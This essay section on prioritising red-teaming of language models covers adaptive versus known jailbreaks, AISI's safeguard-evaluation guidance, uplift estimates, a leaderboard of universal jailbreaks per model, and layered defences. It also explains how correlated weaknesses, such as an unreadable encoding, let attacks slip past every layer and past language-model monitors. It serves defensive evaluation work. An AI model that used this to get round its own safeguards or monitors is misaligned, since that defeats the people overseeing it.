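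None of these three methods learns from a record of how the target itself failed earlier in training. Developers could try this, since they can save versions of a model during training and test them with little compute. A fair test would use only failures from early versions to choose inputs for the final one, then compare the severe failures those inputs reveal with those found by a random sample of the same size and by an automated attacker.

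### What developers and public bodies ask for

Developers' recent reports emphasize adaptive attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 give the number of attempts behind their results. Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for finding new ways of manipulating a model instead of new wordings, and OpenAI requires its own attacker not to settle on one style. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also replay a fixed set of attacks from the 2025 public contest. These practices make tests harder and more varied, but they don't by themselves determine which harms deserve the most effort.

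AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind. These requirements can come from a company's own safety framework, which is how severity enters the process. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out, and collects evidence that they work. AISI wants third parties to gather or review some of this evidence. It also asks for regular retesting after release, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that used to be adequate.

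In May 2025, AISI added a way to connect test results with harm. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring how much effort an attacker needs to get around the safeguards, and testing the parts separately when a combined test is impractical. The underlying paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), feeds this effort into an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI system adds. The model could measure harm in expected deaths or financial damage per year.

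Suppose invoice fraud takes a novice 200 hours without a chatbot's help, and 20 people a year are willing to spend that long. With help from an unprotected chatbot, it takes 50 hours, and 200 people are willing. Safeguards that take 100 hours to get around raise the total to 150 hours, which leaves 40 people. The protected chatbot therefore adds 20 attempts a year, and the developer multiplies these by the chance of success and the damage from each fraud.

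This example also shows why evaluators worry about universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* defines these as jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests. If somebody spends 100 hours finding one and publishes it, everyone else saves those 100 hours. The number of fraudsters goes back up to 200, and the chatbot now adds 180 attempts a year instead of 20. Because a pre-release estimate of the effort needed can become wrong overnight, AISI recommends measuring risk continuously during deployment, for example with repeated tests or a jailbreak bounty.

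Finding a universal jailbreak has become harder but remains possible. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The article describes AISI's first public trends report, from December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but probably not someone planning a serious crime, and automation could reduce the time again.

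A jailbreak can cause severe harm without being universal. AI Frontiers points out that a narrower jailbreak is still dangerous in a high-risk area. A thief who wants one kind of help doesn't need a jailbreak that also gets a model to explain how to build a bomb. Severity and universality are therefore separate reasons to prioritize a finding.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted similar guidance on managing the misuse risk of powerful general-purpose models, and two non-profits, CDT and Data & Society (2024), commented on the draft. Earlier that year, IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) advised using threat modelling to decide where to red-team first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models helps developers comply with the AI Act, which defines risk as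 the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition supports ranking failures by expected harm, but a developer still has to estimate both.

### What known attacks are still good for

If developers can train against known attacks, a company might be tempted to spend its whole budget on new ones. The best argument against this comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. None of the attacks changed in response to the target. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance on four leading models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, which cover cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties:

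| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

An attacker who can break a model for $58 has no reason to invent a new attack. This fits the records of real attacks, which are often simple. A company that tests only for novel attacks could therefore remain vulnerable to the cheapest ones. Testing models with the same set of attacks also makes comparisons between them fairer. It matters which models fail, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can choose the least protected one.

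Known attacks are also useful for checking updates. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had at least as many as the older one. Testing each version only with new attacks could hardly have shown this, because a change in the results might have come from the attacks instead of the model.

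The expert-guided combinations worked much more often than the random ones, but both worked best in mostly the same areas. For the two vulnerable models, the two methods' success rates across the five areas had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same order. A random search without expert guidance may therefore be enough to show which areas need the most attention. This is less certain for the two robust models, because a search that finds no universal jailbreaks gives little evidence of where the remaining weaknesses are.

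It is also easy to overrate a result of zero universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than $10^8$ combinations, so if the sample was evenly drawn, 300,000 or more of these could still be universal jailbreaks. The study also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, including the automated technique that AISI presented in February. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a result of zero. Timm and colleagues call their test a minimal standard for this reason. Failing it is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but a model that passes still needs further testing.

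There is some direct evidence that new attacks find more vulnerabilities. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an automated search that mutated and recombined attacks, kept them varied, and covered six categories of failure. With equal budgets, the search found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 18 for template attacks and 12 for human experts. The researchers rated 21 of the 47 as highly severe and 12 as new attack patterns. The experiment used only one target, and an automated detector with a reported accuracy of 89% screened the replies, so the exact advantage is uncertain.

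Wei and colleagues rank their findings by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, which is more useful to a developer than a success rate. But their search maximises the total vulnerability score across all attacks, which means that many mild failures can outweigh a single disastrous one. Requiring the search to cover every category reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. A search for severe failures would need to weight each finding by the harm it could cause.

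Running known attacks automatically costs little, so a company can run them on every version of the email assistant and treat any serious failure as a reason to delay a release. The skilled testers and most of the remaining budget can go toward finding new attacks that could cause the few harms hardest to undo. If the assistant fails the automated tests, though, the company should fix those weaknesses before paying anyone to look for subtler ones.

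### When testing can't find the failure in time

Some failures will escape all of this, such as those that depend on a hidden trigger or on an attack that nobody has invented yet. A company can still limit the damage. If it caps transfers to new recipients at $100 a day, a theft of $100,000 becomes a theft of $100, and B's expected harm falls from ten cents per email to a hundredth of a cent. The company doesn't need to know which email would have caused the theft. The cap makes the assistant less useful, and a thief could come back every day until somebody noticed, so the company also needs to monitor the account.

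Defences around the model can also make many attacks fail. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an unprotected agent and replayed them with each of three such defences in place (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE). Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections worked again. However, the defences also lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, a large loss for a paid product, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve other defences, most of which failed over 90% of the time once the attacker adapted, although their original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

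Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence, such as separate checks on what the user writes, how the model reasons and what it replies. They compare this to an aeroplane that can land safely after one engine fails. If each of three layers lets through 1% of attacks and their errors are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three.

Safeguards can share weaknesses, just as aeroplane engines can fail together if they share contaminated fuel. Suppose three layers of safeguards each let through about 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, about one attack in a million gets past all three. But if one attack in 1,000 uses an encoding that none of the layers can read, attacks get past all three about 1,000 times as often, even though each layer tested separately still lets through about 1%. In 2024, IAPS warned NIST about common causes that can defeat several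 layers of defence at once. Layers built from the same model or trained on the same attacks seem especially likely to share weaknesses, and an attacker who can see which attempts fail will look for texts that defeat every layer.

The chance that three layers all fail is really

$$P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2),$$

where $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are the failures of the individual layers. To estimate it, the team should collect attacks that get past the first layer and use those to test the second, then use the survivors to test the third. In the encoding example, about a tenth of the attacks that beat the first layer would also beat the second, instead of the expected 1%. A few hundred such attacks would be enough to reveal this. Testing each component separately, as AISI suggests where a combined test is impractical, is much safer with this extra step.

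A monitor can share the same blind spots, particularly if it is another language model reading the same text. AISI has begun attacking AI companies' internal monitors to find such weaknesses. A monitor also has to act before the damage is done. One that raises an alarm an hour after a suspicious payment works well against a thief who takes $100 a day, but it would be too late if the company had allowed the single transfer of $100,000.
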